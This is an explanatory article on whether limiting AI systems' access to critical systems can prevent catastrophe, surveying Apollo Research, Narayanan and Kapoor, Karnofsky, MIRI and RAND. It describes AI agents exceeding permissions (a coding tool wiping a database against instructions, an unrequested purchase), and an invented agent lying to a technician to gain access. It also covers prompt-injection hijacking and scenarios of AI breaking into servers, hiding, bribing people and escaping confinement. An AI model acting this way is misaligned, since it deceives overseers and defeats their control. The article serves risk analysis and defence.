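# Authorized and Unauthorized Access to Dangerous Systems as a Barrier to AI-Caused Catastrophe

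## What it means for an AI model to have access

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as text, images, code or commands for other software. An output affects the world only when a person acts on it or another machine carries it out. Access, broadly defined, is a model's practical ability to read from or act on things outside itself. AI safety researchers study access because some of those things can do great harm, including weapons, laboratories, power stations, large sums of money and the computers used to train new AI models.

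Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools so that they can take a series of actions and not only answer questions. A chatbot can list flights to Lisbon, but an agent with a browser and a card number can also buy the ticket.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, names three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it can "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". Capabilities and propensities are properties of the model and are hard to measure, but access depends on the model's surroundings, so an owner can, at least in principle, list the model's accounts and connections and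 remove some of them. It is an open question whether access is a true bottleneck, meaning that every route to the harm requires it, and the answer depends in large part on whether a system can gain access it was not given.

### Integration, autonomy and authority

When people say that an AI system "runs" a factory or an office, they could be referring to its integration, autonomy, or authority. Integration is a technical connection that lets a model's outputs read from or act on another system. Autonomy is the number of steps a model takes without a person approving each one. Authority is whether a model's decisions take effect, or bind others, without a further decision by a person. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

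Suppose a factory engineer presses a button, and a model with a live feed from the factory's sensors writes three sentences on the state of the boilers. This is integration alone, because the model takes only one step per press and makes no decisions.

An agent would have autonomy alone if it spent two days working on a mathematical proof on a computer with no network connection, writing and running its own test programs without anyone checking on it. At the end, it would produce a file that a mathematician could read or delete.

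A model can have authority without other forms of access, and a chat window is enough for this. Suppose a benefits office adopts the rule that a model's verdict on a claim is final. A clerk types in the details of each claim and copies the answer, yes or no, into the register. The model isn't connected to the register and never takes more than one step, yet its answer decides whether a family gets money. Since there is no connection to cut, the office would have to change the rule to remove the model's authority.

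### Four routes to a critical system

A critical system is one whose misuse or failure could cause mass harm, such as a power grid, nuclear command or the training of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time). The most obvious way for a model to gain access to one is for the system's owner to grant it, which is called authorized access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which studies deception by advanced AI models, expect owners to grant a great deal of access because it makes a capable model more useful and because their rivals will be granting it too. Granting this access breaks no rules, but harm can follow if the model errs or pursues something the owner did not intend.

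A model can also gain access by breaking in. It can exploit a software flaw, or use a password it finds in a forgotten file, to enter a system that nobody opened to it. This is unauthorized access, which includes any access a model obtains beyond what it was granted, whether by breaking in or by deceiving a person.

Access gained by deception is hard to classify as either a grant or a break-in. For example, a maintenance agent at a water company might falsely report that a backup has failed and that the repair requires write access to the valve controller's folder. If the technician on duty, who has the right to give that access, gives it, the agent has bypassed no security control, and the log entry looks exactly like an honest grant. The technician's act is formally authorized, but it rests on a false belief about what the access is for.

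Stix and colleagues divide the ways society could become vulnerable into human-led and AI-led, and the technician fits under both. The human-led kind includes choices people make based on incorrect assumptions about the AI system, while the AI-led kind covers systems that get around the limits people placed on them. A shorter account of the same work, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), notes that the two may operate together.

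A workable convention is to treat a grant of access as unauthorized if it resulted from false outputs by the model, and as authorized if the person granting it heard a true account and agreed, even foolishly. No definition will settle some cases, such as when the account is true but selective, or when an agent sends so many requests for approval that its user starts clicking yes from habit. These cases matter because the usual remedies for intrusion, such as fixing software flaws, don't address them. Requiring a second person's approval might help, as might leaving the model no way to ask for access. Stix and colleagues judge that the risk of an email assistant manipulating its user into granting more permissions is likely low, provided that it has no way to prompt the user for them.

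The remaining route is compromise by an outsider, in which a person or group without rights to a model or its permissions takes control of them by hijacking, theft or tampering. A common method of hijacking is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, causing the agent to act against its user's intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe such attacks as particularly difficult to defend against, because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A hijacked agent still has only the permissions its owner gave it, which limits the damage. But someone who steals the model itself can run the copy on other machines, where the owner's limits don't apply.

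### Two frameworks for describing access

Stix and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities a model would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Waiting for agreement before setting a rule would take a long time, so they focus on factors outside the model, which they divide into deployment context, affordances and permissions.

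The deployment context is a use case together with its environment. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets share an environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would have severe effects, and the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond, so one failure sets off others. Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as examples.

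Affordances are "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to an AI system, such as internet access, a cloud account, a tool that runs code, or a way to communicate with other AI systems. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance for a given kind of action. Either can exist without the other. An AI system may be able to access and read a social media site but lack permission to publish there. Or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it can't use the permission until someone supplies the connection.

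These two absences differ in how much protection they give. A missing affordance stops the action, for as long as it stays missing. A missing permission stops the action only if some mechanism enforces it, and some permissions exist merely as instructions. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding tool that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it explicitly to change nothing. The tool had no permission to do this, and the connection carried the command all the same. (How owners set and enforce limits in practice is a subject of its own.)

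Bengio and colleagues use a similar scheme with partly different words.

| What the term describes | Bengio and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | Criticality: the importance of the systems or processes with which the AI system interacts | Deployment context: the use case and the specific environment |
| What the system can reach | Access: the resources and channels through which it can affect the world | Affordances: the resources and opportunities for affecting the world |
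| What it may do | Permissions: authorizations to take specific actions | Permissions: authorizations to use its capabilities through its affordances |

"Access" in the middle row means nearly the same as "affordances". In everyday use, "access" also includes permission, so "affordance" is the better word for the resource or channel alone. The top row matches less closely, because criticality is a grading of the surrounding systems, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms, whereas a deployment context also includes what the AI system is there to do.

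Bengio and colleagues cite the Apollo Research paper for their three factors, and Charlotte Stix, its first author, belonged to their writing group. The agreement between the two frameworks therefore should not count as independent confirmation that these are the right three factors. Both frameworks also have a gap, because neither lists authority separately. The model in the benefits office has no affordance in the register and no permission to write to it. Stix and colleagues could catch this case under deployment context, as part of the use case, but an owner who checked only a list of connections and permissions would miss it.

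### One assistant at four settings

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have issued official guidance on connecting AI to physical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists risks of using AI with operational technology, which roughly means the computers that control physical equipment. These risks include bypassed safety processes and process models that drift over time, so that the software's picture of the plant is no longer accurate.

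Take an invented electricity grid operator whose control room keeps supply equal to demand across a region. It buys an AI assistant.

At the most cautious setting, the assistant reads measurements and writes summaries for the engineers. A wrong summary might leave out a line that is close to overheating, but the engineers still have their alarms and displays, so the error would cause harm only if they missed the problem there too. A hijacked assistant, or one whose goals conflict with its owner's, could mislead the engineers more carefully. It could also leak live measurements if it has any channel to the outside. These show which lines carry more power than neighbouring lines could take over, which would be useful to a saboteur.

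If the assistant can recommend actions, such as lowering the output of one power station and raising that of another, a wrong recommendation takes effect only if an engineer agrees. The engineer's review is a real check in the first month, but it may be much weaker at four in the morning after a year of sound advice. The assistant then holds in practice an authority that the rules still give to the engineer. Bengio and colleagues classify such over-reliance, when it spreads across a whole society, as passive loss of control, distinct from the active kind in which AI systems undermine control. Drift also causes harm here, because advice based on an outdated picture of the grid is wrong in the same direction every time. Hostile advice could come as a series of steps that are each reasonable but together leave the region without reserves.

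At the next setting, the assistant acts by itself within fixed limits. For example, it may change the output of the power stations by up to 50 megawatts once every five minutes, and a separate controller that the assistant cannot access rejects anything larger. One wrong command would do little harm, but twelve in the same direction add up to 600 megawatts in an hour, about the output of a large coal-fired unit. An owner who considers only the size of each change will therefore underestimate how much the limit allows. A hostile sequence of commands would use the whole allowance, in the worst direction, on the evening of highest demand, but the owner can work out that worst case beforehand and decide whether the grid would survive it.

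Finally, the assistant can both act and change the limits on its actions, perhaps because the engineers no longer wanted to raise the cap by hand every winter. Its connection to the power stations is the same, and on an ordinary day it does the same things as before, but the cap is now only a default that it has the authority to change. A wrong output may now follow from ordinary steps, such as lifting the cap to meet a forecast shortage when the forecast rests on a broken sensor. A hostile output could lift the cap, take several power stations off the grid together and cancel the engineers' own accounts. The harm would then depend on the equipment's physical protection and how fast crews can restore supply by hand. The owner can no longer compute a worst case from the limits, because the assistant can change them. Stix and colleagues give a similar example from cloud computing, where an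 AI system that can create accounts and manage credentials can raise its own privileges.

Each setting describes the access the owner granted. An outsider who hijacks the assistant starts with that access. A model skilled enough at intrusion, or at misleading engineers, could start at the first setting and end at the last. Finding out whether real models do anything like this requires experiments and incident records.

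### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that writes summaries would get an account that can only read measurements. An assistant that raises and lowers the output of power stations could not change its own cap, since an engineer can do that.

Stix and colleagues apply the rule to an assistant that summarizes and answers a person's email. The proposed design has four affordances (the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files) and four permissions (to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments). They first remove internet access, which the assistant doesn't need to answer emails, and permission to delete, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They then narrow the rest. With access to all files, the assistant could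 attach any of them to an email, so the owner might restrict it to one folder or require the user's approval before anything is sent. The calendar might show only which hours are free. Downloads could bring in malware, so the owner might allow only certain file types or none. Some restrictions make the assistant less useful. For example, limiting it to one email thread at a time prevents it from leaking the rest of the inbox but also from drawing on it. Stix and colleagues don't consider outside attackers in this exercise, which is a weakness because an inbox is full of text from strangers.

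The rule removes permissions that a task does not need, but it does not settle whether an AI system should do the task at all. If the task is to run the grid, even the minimum permissions give the system a lot of control. Stix and colleagues therefore judge the deployment context separately, and hold that some deployments, such as the direct control of nuclear weapons, should be rejected whatever the benefits and safeguards.

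### What counts as a catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ widely in how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this would include the wiped database. Bengio and colleagues include only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

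To build a scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the database case and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had only wanted to know the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

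The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. It comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which put the threshold for a national-level event at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data; Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They plot damage of $d$ dollars on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100,

$$s = 100 \cdot \frac{\log_{10} d}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})},$$

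where 100 stands for $550 trillion. The threshold falls at 62. The mildest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, comes out at about 71, so nothing in the set lies near the line, and its exact place matters little for sorting these cases.

It could matter for others. The same 2011 assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million, a tenth of the figure for data, and by that standard a fairly modest attack on a grid would count as a national event. A second weakness is that the degrees are meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both, so a disaster that is terrible but soon over scores as highly persistent. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact.

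For questions about access, the degrees of loss of control work better as a measure of harm than as a description of who is in control. An outsider who hijacks the grid operator's assistant and blacks out a region for weeks causes severe harm without losing control of anything. A catastrophe is therefore harm on the scale of bounded or strict loss of control, whether it is caused by a model that nobody can stop, a model controlled by an attacker, or a malfunction in a system whose owner gave it too much access.

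## Theoretical arguments about access as a barrier

The core argument for treating access as a barrier is that a model cannot cause harm without the means to do so. Even a model that knows exactly how to black out a region cannot do it if it runs on a computer with no network connection and nobody acts on its outputs. This holds whatever the model's goals are, so an owner who withholds the means limits the harm from a hostile model, a faulty one, or one that a criminal has hijacked, without having to find out which it is.

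The broadest version of the claim that access is a bottleneck is true by definition, because it counts everything through which a model could do harm as "means". The claim is useful for preventing harm only if particular people can withhold the means that matter and keep withholding them. Theorists disagree about whether they can.

### Limiting power instead of capability

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for keeping capable AI systems from holding enough power to cause a catastrophe. They describe a chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power (the ability to change their surroundings), and more power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will keep rising indefinitely, so they focus on limiting power. People who fear superintelligence (AI far more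 able than humans at nearly everything) tend to think that nothing can stop a capable system from becoming powerful, so they try to give powerful systems harmless goals.

Most of their safeguards come from older branches of engineering. Besides least privilege, they list fail-safes that return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold, and designs that let people reverse its changes. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. They have little confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because they expect the person to start approving actions without scrutiny or the cautious owner to lose out to a less safe competitor. For work that needs superhuman speed, their model is the nuclear reactor, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast tasks and people control the whole system.

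Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends this argument to AI systems that improve themselves. Many limits on a system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so a better technical design doesn't remove them. Rewriting its own code may make a model a better programmer, but it doesn't give the model a banking license or the key to a laboratory. The words "should be" make the claim partly a recommendation, and the descriptive part stops being true if owners remove the external limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which is a large gap in an argument about catastrophe because weapons are among the systems that matter most.

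Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger of powerful AI very seriously, gives some support to the view that access is a barrier. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he allows that technology, culture and economic interaction may help explain why humans dominate the planet, and that intelligence alone may not. A highly intelligent model without access to the technology and trade of its time might then have little power. But Carlsmith also points out that non-human agents can form groups and create technology of their own.

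In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue that a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. When a model acts on its own, they think the danger depends on a combination of properties, including capability, autonomy and external access, and they do not assume that advanced systems must become autonomous. This makes sense, because autonomy depends partly on how the owner sets up the system. A model that could run a factory for a month can still be set to stop and wait after every step. They add, however, that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A saboteur could ask a model for one step at a time and carry out each one himself. Keeping him away from the equipment would hinder him, but making the model wait for approval would not, because he is the one who approves each step.

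### The time it takes to build new means

A model that can't reach existing weapons might design new ones, and in some takeover scenarios an AI system does so within weeks, hiring people to do the physical work. Sceptics answer that new technology also requires precision manufacturing, particular raw materials, repeated testing, and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. More thinking doesn't obviously shorten such projects. The number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without a clear matching rise in the pace of scientific or economic progress. A program's mastery of the game of Go in a day is not much of a guide either, because Go has fixed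 rules and the program could practice against itself, while chemistry requires waiting for physical reactions.

Defenders of the scenarios reply that a better designer needs fewer experiments, much as a practiced player finishes a video game in a fraction of the usual time. They add that a system with many candidate technologies needs only one for which reasoning can mostly replace trial and error. The disagreement therefore depends on how far reasoning can substitute for physical testing. It would be strong evidence against the sceptics if a model directed an industrial product from first design to mass production in weeks, using ordinary suppliers. Their view would gain support if research departments used very capable models for years and development times stayed the same.

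Even if the sceptics are right, these delays protect only against weapons that have yet to be built. Power grids, arsenals and well-equipped laboratories already exist, and a model that gains control of one avoids the fifteen-year delay. Access to existing systems therefore matters more the longer new weapons take to build.

### The logic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a model, or an outsider using it, could reach a critical system by $n$ routes, and that route $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ in a given year. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

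$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Take four invented values: 0.10 for an owner granting access that turns out to be dangerous, 0.05 for a break-in by the model, 0.05 for access by deception, and 0.02 for compromise by an outsider. Then

$$P = 1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.20.$$

If the owner never grants dangerous access, the largest route closes completely, but the chance of harm is still about 0.12, more than half of the original risk. The alternative is to leave all four routes open and put a check on the dangerous system itself, such as a mechanical device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast no matter who sent the command. If that check fails one time in ten, whatever the route, the chance of harm falls to about 0.02, so in this example an unreliable check that covers every route reduces the risk far more than completely closing the largest one.

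Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers. Blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from that pathway, but a claim about overall risk must also account for other pathways and shared weaknesses. The table shows how the example changes if models become much better at intrusion and the chance of a break-in rises from 0.05 to 0.50.

| Situation | Break-in at 0.05 | Break-in at 0.50 |
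|---|---|---|
| All four routes open, no check | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| No dangerous grants, no check | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| All routes open, check fails one time in ten | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| All routes open, check fails half the time | 0.10 | 0.29 |

At the higher value, an owner who grants nothing barely lowers the risk. The check still helps a great deal, but only if its own failure rate stays put. A check made of software may give way to the same skill that got the model in, which moves the example from the third row to the fourth. A mechanical stop is as reliable against a brilliant intruder as against a clumsy one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between consequential capability and the capacity for control,

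$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

and caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has become inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have had a margin to spare.

The assumption of independence also affects these estimates. If the four routes tend to succeed in the same years, the total is lower than 0.20, and it can fall as far as 0.10, the value of the largest route. But if a route's success makes the check more likely to fail, this can raise the risk substantially. For example, one administrator's account might both open the control network and switch off the turbine's protection. If a model has a one-in-twenty chance of getting hold of that account, the risk with the check in place is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02$, or about 0.07, more than three times the owner's estimate of 0.02.

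Closing one route may also change the others. A model without a network connection has fewer ways to break in or deceive anyone, so refusing the connection might also halve the chances of a break-in and of deception, leaving about 0.07 instead of 0.12. But a model or attacker with a fixed aim could put more effort into the remaining routes. If this doubled the chance of a break-in, about 0.16 would be left. An owner can't use the formula to predict which of these will happen, but it does show why an assurance that a model hasn't been given access is very different from an assurance that it can't get access.

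### Whether people will withhold access at all

In the example, the owner decides whether to grant access. One objection to relying on access limits is that owners will gladly grant access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI, has published this argument in a series of essays that represent only their individual authors' views. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that powerful AI systems will not need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will give them control.

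The essay begins by observing that developers give AI models far more access than early safety researchers expected. Those researchers debated how strictly developers would isolate an advanced model. Some doubted that most laboratories would cut it off from every network, but they assumed nobody would give it free access to the open internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code, often with little oversight, and businesses hurry to connect them to every tool and database they have. They do so because it works. In 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 percent, and everyone else soon has to match an improvement like that.

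In a hypothetical example, two trading firms use equally good AI systems. The first employs a team to study each recommendation, question the model about its reasons and run tests before trading. The second follows the recommendations blindly. Once the systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day. On this view, owners who insist on understanding their systems will lose to owners who don't.

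Taking access back is harder than granting it. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI looks like letting 100 more people die each week. The essay's other example is from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. Switching off AI in an emergency would require far more agreement, and many people would dispute the threat.

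Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom in safety are common, and cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. They argue that these races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They also find that caution was an advantage in self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most careful of four companies, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. They give social media as a counterexample, where harm is hard to trace to a product and neither the market nor regulators did much about it. A blackout caused by an AI system would probably be traceable, like a car crash, while a slow loss of human judgment in a control room would be harder to trace, like the harm from social media.

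The trading example leaves out a third firm, which could let its AI trade at full speed while a separate program caps the size of every position and halts trading after a set loss. This firm wouldn't understand its trades any better than the firm that trades blindly, and it would give up some profit, but it would keep nearly all of the speed. The MIRI essay's conclusion holds only if even inexpensive limits like these cost firms too much to keep under competition, and if failures are rare or obscure enough that careless owners aren't punished before they outcompete careful ones. Records of how much authority owners have delegated to AI can test this. The essay's case would be weaker if power companies or hospitals kept firm limits on capable models for years and stayed in business, or if they took access back after accidents. All of this is consistent with the claim that withholding dangerous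 means from AI would work if people did it.

### Taking access, or paying for it

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity even if the owners of dangerous systems refuse them access. He assumes that the AI systems coordinate against people and sets aside whether they would want to. He supposes only that they can do what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer, not that they are superintelligent, and their advantage is that there are many of them.

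The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second, so the computing effort that went into training could instead pay for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of running time. That is several hundred million copies for about a year each, or 5 to 10 percent as many workers as the whole world has. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which would run more copies.

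People could also withdraw the systems' means by switching off the servers. Karnofsky expects the systems to respond by acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they can operate without the risk of being shut down. They might persuade, bribe or threaten people into renting it for them. Or they might exploit security flaws to use a company's servers while the servers appeared to be doing the company's work. Since the headquarters would officially belong to humans, the authorities would have trouble detecting it.

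Karnofsky also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a small share of computers. One system might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies, and make money to rent more servers. To an observer, this could look like ordinary people running a trading business. He thinks this world may be more dangerous in many ways, because a lone system would face little competition for all the computers that nobody was using for AI. If he is right, limiting how much AI people run increases what a single escaped system could gain.

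His plan, however, requires the system to succeed at all five steps: finding a security hole, moving to suitable machines, staying hidden, earning money and recruiting people. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 3 percent of the time. If each succeeds nine times in ten, it works 59 percent of the time. Modest improvements at each step therefore greatly raise the chance of overall success, and a system that can fail quietly and try again does better still. Defenders also have advantages. Governments can freeze bank accounts and blockade openly held territory, and a system that depends on a human front man is in trouble if he changes his mind.

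The argument depends heavily on Karnofsky's impression that security holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. He supports this with lists of serious breaches and quotations. The argument would be weaker if models that easily found flaws in tests could not use them to gain lasting, hidden control of well-defended servers, or if defenders with the same models fixed flaws faster than intruders found them. Experiments and incident reports could provide evidence of either.

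*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI system could gain power by recruiting people, even if society resists. It considers the objection that power has something like an efficient market, because a society notices strange events and pushes back, while a computer stays open to the same trick until someone repairs it. The essay replies that Lenin and Hitler overcame such resistance, and that an AI system could back many human proxies at once and drop the ones who failed. The heads of AI companies would be natural targets because their products write software that runs nearly everywhere. As evidence that people are easy to manipulate, the essay cites users who have damaged their own lives under the influence of chatbots.

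These users, however, rarely have access to anything dangerous, and the essay supposes that they are more mentally ill than average. Few of the many people who have wanted to be dictators succeeded, and some of the methods used by those who did, such as physical presence and intimidation, work less well in text. A better test would be whether models can get people with real responsibilities to break rules they understand when doing so would hurt their own interests.

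### A model with only a text channel

An older debate concerns whether people could confine a very intelligent system by allowing it only to exchange text with a few trusted, supervised staff. The system could then act only through the people who read its text, and pessimists think this would be enough for it to escape. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects pessimistic statements, including the remark that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and might lose control to something smarter than themselves. The analogy leaves out that people, unlike the tigers, get to build the cage and decide what goes into it. It does show why the debate turned to persuasion, since a confined system can get out only if someone lets it out.

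Narayanan and Kapoor agree that keeping a vastly superior mind in a box would be terrifying, but doubt that anyone will have to do it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They criticize existing tests of persuasion because the stakes for subjects are too low. Subjects might only have to state a belief or give up a £20 bonus to charity. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to maximize human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that this misses their comparison, which is between AI and trained people who use tools, including AI.

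Their prediction could be correct and access would still be possible, because a gatekeeper can do something disastrous without believing that it goes against her interests. The water company's technician, for instance, thought she was having a backup repaired. We can infer little about deception from a prediction about self-interest, and deception is the more likely way to gain access that staff grant several times a day.

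A confined system also affects the world through its useful answers. A drug, circuit or trading strategy it designs takes effect when someone uses it. The MIRI essay adds that a superintelligent system's best plans would often be too complex for people to follow, just as a novice can't see why a grandmaster made a particular move. The owner can refuse to carry out anything the staff don't understand, but then loses much of what made the system worth building and ends up in the position of the slower trading firm.

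Confining an AI depends on the people outside resisting both trickery and temptation. Trials could show whether they do. If informed gatekeepers with their own money or jobs at stake kept refusing to release increasingly capable models, this would support confinement. A few failures could justify adding a second gatekeeper, but a failure rate that rose with each new model would be much harder to fix.

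### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues think that limits on deployment, affordances and permissions can reduce risk now and in the near future, but that these limits will erode. As models improve, commercial and strategic pressure to authorize access will grow, and the models may also become better at gaining unauthorized access by getting around restrictions. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently advanced system has, or could obtain by itself, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

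In Stix and colleagues' account, a malfunction triggers the loss of control. It may be misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a pure malfunction, in which the system simply fails. They give the example of older language models that, when asked about a certain rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving misalignment would not be enough, because people can seldom foresee a pure malfunction and nobody can prove in advance that a system will never have one. Stix and colleagues call every deployment a roll of the dice, with another roll each time the system or its surroundings change. They conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability end in a loss of control.

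Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and their claim that a disaster will "eventually" happen depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant chance $p$ each year, the chance of at least one disaster in $t$ years is $1 - (1 - p)^t$. At $p = 0.02$ this is about 18 percent after ten years and 64 percent after fifty, and it approaches 100 percent as $t$ grows. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, starting from the same 0.02, the total over all future years would be only about 4 percent. The conclusion therefore holds only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, because they recommend holding the danger in permanent suspension with monitoring, testing before deployment, emergency plans and technical controls. They think this may be possible in theory but will be hard to keep up.

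The comparison of the state of vulnerability to a bomb waiting for a spark also assumes that a single trigger is enough to cause disaster. Aircraft and power stations have faults all the time, but these seldom end in disaster because backups and crews usually stop them. A malfunction without misalignment would have to be severe, and continue despite people's efforts to stop it, before it caused a loss of control. Misalignment is the more worrying trigger because a misaligned system might work against the backups.

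Under this definition, a system that could obtain the access by itself already counts, even if its owner has granted it almost none. So if a system is capable enough, society can stay out of the state of vulnerability only with barriers that the system can't get past, because refusing to grant it access isn't enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the competitive pressure on which this argument depends. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, which would discourage owners from giving up control. They also compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents, which mainly harm the country that was careless, so countries never raced to neglect safety. But their argument covers only civilian uses, and much of the strategic pressure that Stix and colleagues have in mind is military. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, illustrates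 that pressure. It rejects their view that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs, but still concludes that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. A defense ministry that accepted this conclusion would have a reason to connect models to its systems sooner.

Stix and colleagues' argument would be weaker if models improved for several generations without gaining broader permissions in energy, defense and AI research. It would also be weaker if widely connected systems malfunctioned many times and safeguards contained every malfunction. Evidence from military systems would be the most informative, but governments keep most of it secret.

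## Scenario studies of what a catastrophe would require

A scenario study starts from a disaster, such as a nuclear war, and works backwards to what would have to be true for an AI system to cause it. The method suits questions about access because it replaces the vague idea of dangerous means with specific ones, such as a launch system or a chemical plant, each of which has an owner.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied scenario analysis to human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

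### RAND's test of human extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes the project's method. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this. The team chose three hazards commonly seen as threats to the species: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each, they asked whether an AI system could use it to kill everyone, not just to cause the collapse of civilization. They set aside whether it would have a motive to do so.

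For nuclear war, they assumed that the AI system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. They concluded that some people would probably survive even this. The warheads could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few of them to irradiate all farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Because this analysis assumes that the AI system can already launch the weapons, it is not evidence that the barriers around them would hold.

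The number of survivors also matters in the pathogen case. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors out of 8.1 billion, a disease would have to spare no more than about one person in 2.7 million. The team did not consider this impossible. They saw the main obstacle in the communities that would isolate themselves once they knew of the danger, because the AI system would have to reach those too. By then it might not be running, since the power stations and data centers it depends on need staff. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the RAND report at length, gives the verdict: the team could not determine whether extinction was likely this way and could not rule it out. (Despite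 the headline, the study was an analysis on paper, without players.)

The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". People could cause this disaster without AI, however, and the report says "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

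Vermeer and his colleagues also considered the hazards in combination. A disease that left survivors could still lead to human extinction if a nuclear war followed, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The findings on each hazard alone therefore understate what an AI system could do with several of them, although it would also have to get past more people to acquire them all.

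### The four requirements

Across the three cases, the team found four things that an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and its actions stay hidden
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

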